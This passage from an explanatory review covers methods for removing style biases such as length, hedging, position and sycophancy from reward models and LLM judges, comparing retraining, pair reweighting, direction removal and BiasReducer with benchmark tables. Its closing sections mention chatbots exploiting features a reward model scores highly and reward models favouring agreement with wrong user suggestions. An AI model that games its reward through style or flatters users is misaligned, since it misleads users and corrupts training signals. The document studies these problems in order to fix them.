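Some of the gain could come from JudgeBiasBench's filter, which kept only rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with people. Both bias-aware reward models also improved slightly on RM-Bench, which includes pairs in which the correct answer has the better style. But Zhou and colleagues report only the overall score, so the models could have done worse on those pairs.

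They conclude that the method largely preserves general ability. This is truer of the reward models than of the LLM judge, which scored lower on all four general benchmarks than when it was trained the same way without the biased pairs. (The fourth benchmark, RMB, isn't in the table.) JudgeBench accuracy fell by 2.6 to 4.0 points for all three models.

The training examples matter much more than the loss function. With the ordinary loss, the biased pairs alone cut the Qwen reward model's sensitivity rate from 33.3% to 14.4%, and its JudgeBench accuracy rose to 63.1%. The new loss without the biased pairs cut the rate only to 30.4%. Increasing the biased pairs from one for every four ordinary pairs to one for every ordinary pair didn't help the LLM judge. Its sensitivity rate was 11.9%, and its RewardBench accuracy fell to 75.2%.

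The training and test cues come from the same list, so these results don't show whether the models learned to ignore style in general. Training on eleven of the twelve biases and testing on the remaining one would be more informative.

### Changing what training optimises

A developer can also design the training objective to separate style from quality. ODIN, a method from 2024, separates length from quality in the reward head. This is the last layer of the model, which converts the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. ODIN addresses one feature, length, which the developer has chosen in advance.

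RightDiff, the method of Chen and colleagues, covers more features. It trains a model to list the differences between two answers, label each one material or immaterial, turn the material ones into grading criteria, and only then choose. The training reward is

$$R = R_{\text{out}} \cdot R_{\text{align}}$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{align}}$ measures how well the model's stated differences and criteria match a reference list. A correct verdict that covers half of the list receives 0.5, so a model that picks the right answer because of that answer's headings receives little reward. The number of claims that count is capped at the number of items on the reference list, so the model can't raise its reward by listing dozens of differences.

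A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, generates the reference lists. Its instructions define length and decorative formatting as immaterial unless the question asks for them, so the method depends on that definition and on how well the larger model applies it.

### Which training pairs teach the bias?

*Patterning in Practice* keeps the training pairs and gives each one its own weight in the loss. To choose the weights, Wang and colleagues estimate how the model's loss on each split of RM-Bench would change if a given pair counted for slightly more. They call this the pair's susceptibility:

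$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\text{Cov}[\phi,\, \ell_j - L]$$

Here $\phi$ is the loss on one split, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. The covariance is over many small variations of the trained model. If the variations that fit pair $j$ unusually well also do well on Hard, giving the pair more weight should improve performance on Hard.

The researchers then set a target of higher accuracy on Hard and lower accuracy on Easy, and calculate the weights that should come closest to it. They want lower accuracy on Easy because some of the model's accuracy there comes from style. Finally, they train the reward model again with the new weights.

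The coarse target treats each split as a whole, and the fine target divides each split into five subject areas. The reward model is Gemma 2 9B. The last two columns are rough calculations using the earlier log-odds formula.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 | Content $c$ | Style $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
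| Coarse target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Fine target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Neither target made the model better at recognising content. The coarse one also caused accuracy to collapse on harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues traced most of this collapse to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what changes. That finding led them to the fine target, which raised the overall RM-Bench score by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points. RewardBench 2 is the fairer test because the method's goal comes from RM-Bench.

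The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced bias in the 2- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, and they worked partially for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the training pairs and not just one model's quirks.

### Removing a direction from a finished model

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. Their method assumes that a feature such as hedging corresponds roughly to one direction in the model's activations, the numbers that represent an answer inside the model.

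To find the direction for hedging, they write the same answers in two ways. One version starts with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other with "The answer is". They run both through the reward model and record the activations just before the reward head. They then average the activations of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1:

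$$p = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{hedged}} - \bar{h}_{\text{direct}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{hedged}} - \bar{h}_{\text{direct}} \rVert}$$

For every new answer with activation $h$, they remove the part that lies along $p$ before the reward head calculates the score:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose the reward head multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by −2, then adds the results.

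| Answer | Activation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct | (5, 0) | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Correct, hedged | (6.8, 2.4) | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Wrong, direct | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 4.8 |

The hedge lowers the correct answer's score by 3 points, so it loses to the wrong answer. After the correction, the hedge has no effect, and both correct answers win.

For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, removing the direction raised the share of hedged correct answers that scored above direct wrong ones from 46% to 72%, close to the model's accuracy without hedges. Its preference for direct wording also began to depend on whether it could answer the question. Before the removal, it scored a correct answer higher without a hedge than with one 98% of the time on questions it could answer and 94% of the time on those it couldn't. Afterward, the figures were 65% and 39%.

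The hedged test answers appear to use the same phrase that defined the direction, which makes the test easier. A check on RewardBench 2 used ordinary answers. In the 257 cases where the correction changed a reward model's choice, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the new choices at 3.29 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.40 for the old ones. The correction therefore works on other wording, but this check doesn't show that the new choices were more correct.

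Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. When Fein and colleagues applied the method to their confidence labels, the correlation between the preferred label and accuracy fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model, and only a half-strength correction avoided the loss. For Skywork's Qwen3-8B model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39.

The five reward models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before and after the hedging correction, and 69.3% after combined corrections for hedging, length, position and confidence labels. The statistical test only rules out a loss of five points or more. That margin is wide, since about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

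### Long correct answers that lose

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove length bias by selecting their training data. For Skywork-Reward-V2, they selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, according to Wang and colleagues. Fein and colleagues found that such efforts can produce the opposite bias.

The experiment used school maths problems because a solution can be much longer without becoming less correct. A small Llama model wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words, and then expanded the correct one to about 477 words. The table shows how often, in percent, each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

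| Reward model | Short correct, before | Long correct, before | Short correct, after | Long correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

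The old DeBERTa model strongly favoured long solutions. It scored 83.7% only because of length, and without that preference it did no better than chance. The four newer models all marked long solutions down, and the AllenAI model lost 25 points. In these cases a wrong solution beat a correct one, though a reader might reasonably prefer 171 words to 477 if both were correct. Some of the drop could come from mistakes the small model introduced while expanding the solutions. Removing the length direction closed most of the gap for three of the newer models, but for Skywork's Llama model the change wasn't statistically significant.

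The newer models don't penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, the AllenAI model's scores correlated with length at 0.37, and the correction raised this to 0.44. Longer answers may be better on this benchmark, but a correction that counteracts a penalty on long maths solutions can still strengthen a preference for long answers elsewhere.

The method also reduced position bias in multiple-choice questions. DeBERTa's accuracy on maths questions varied with the position of the correct option, and the correction reduced the standard deviation from 27.7 points to 4.3. The newer models had smaller position biases, and the correction reduced them less consistently.

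### Why agreement is harder to remove

The method worked poorly on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question and looked for a direction that separated agreeing with the suggestion from disagreeing with it. On questions the AllenAI model could answer without the suggestion, removing this direction lowered its agreement with wrong suggestions only from 52% to 50%, averaged over the four sets of questions. On questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 82% to 28%. The direction seems to have encoded both deference to the user and the useful information in a suggestion.

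The other resistant bias is a preference for text typical of particular language models. The researchers measured how much more likely each answer was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated the result with the reward score. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in strength, but for some language models it was 0.2 to 0.4. They argue that this bias can't be removed using a single direction, because style is mixed up with content. Part of the correlation may be justified, since if a model family writes better answers, its style will also be associated with higher scores.

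### Choosing the correction automatically

Fein and colleagues have to decide in advance which bias to remove. BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, starts with a list of attributes and chooses among them for each new set of answers. It edits the weights $w$ of the reward head:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

where $C_a$ is the direction for attribute $a$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the edit. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the same kind of correction as before, because removing a direction from a linear reward head has the same effect on the score as removing it from the activation.

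BiasReducer instead finds the directions by training an encoder to represent each attribute with one number, using both natural differences, such as word counts, and rewrites that add or remove the attribute. It then chooses the strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed amount.

For a new set of answers, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores. This doesn't require data on which answers people prefer, but without that data BiasReducer can't distinguish a harmful bias from a useful preference. If the longer answers in a dataset are more complete, scores will vary strongly with length, and BiasReducer may remove a useful preference for longer answers.

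The version that combines several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models on RM-Bench Hard from 52.5% to 60.8%. It raised accuracy by 18.0 points on the Arena pairs in which style favours the less preferred answer, and by 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench. It also outperformed two methods that retrain the reward model. In all three tests, however, style favours the worse answer, so a new bias towards plain answers would also raise the scores. The accuracy lost on other pairs can be large. The coarse target in *Patterning in Practice* lost as much on Easy as it gained on Hard.

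### Training a chatbot on the corrected score

Every method requires some knowledge of the bias, though the form varies. The table also lists the main tests of each method.

| Method | What the developer supplies | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | Types of mistake, and judges to find difficult pairs | Benchmarks |
| Bias-aware training | A list of biases, and wrong answers that show them | Benchmarks |
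| RightDiff | A rule for which differences matter | Benchmarks, and training a chatbot |
| Patterning | A benchmark that separates style from correctness | Benchmarks |
| Direction removal | Examples with and without the feature | Benchmarks, and choosing the best of 64 answers |
| BiasReducer | A list of attributes, and rewrites that vary them | Benchmarks, choosing the best answer, and training two chatbots |

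Benchmark gains alone don't show that a corrected reward model is safe to train on, because the chatbot may shift to another feature that the reward model scores highly. A test closer to real use is to have the reward model choose the best of 64 answers. On maths problems, removing the length direction from the reward model almost eliminated the correlation between score and length among answers to the same question, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

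Chen and colleagues trained chatbots with direct preference optimisation on RightDiff's choices and report that the chatbots did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval without giving longer answers. Both benchmarks use LLM judges, so other aspects of style could have contributed to the improvement.

The BiasReducer experiment tests a corrected score more directly. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with the original and the edited versions of a Mistral-7B reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the chatbots' answers for quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy. The edited version led to less verbosity and sycophancy at similar quality. This result is compatible with the failure to remove sycophancy with a single direction, which came from a different test of whether a reward model accepts a user's wrong suggestion.

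The quality rating itself comes from an LLM judge. None of the three ratings measures confident wording, so they can't show whether the chatbots dropped hedges along with the padding.
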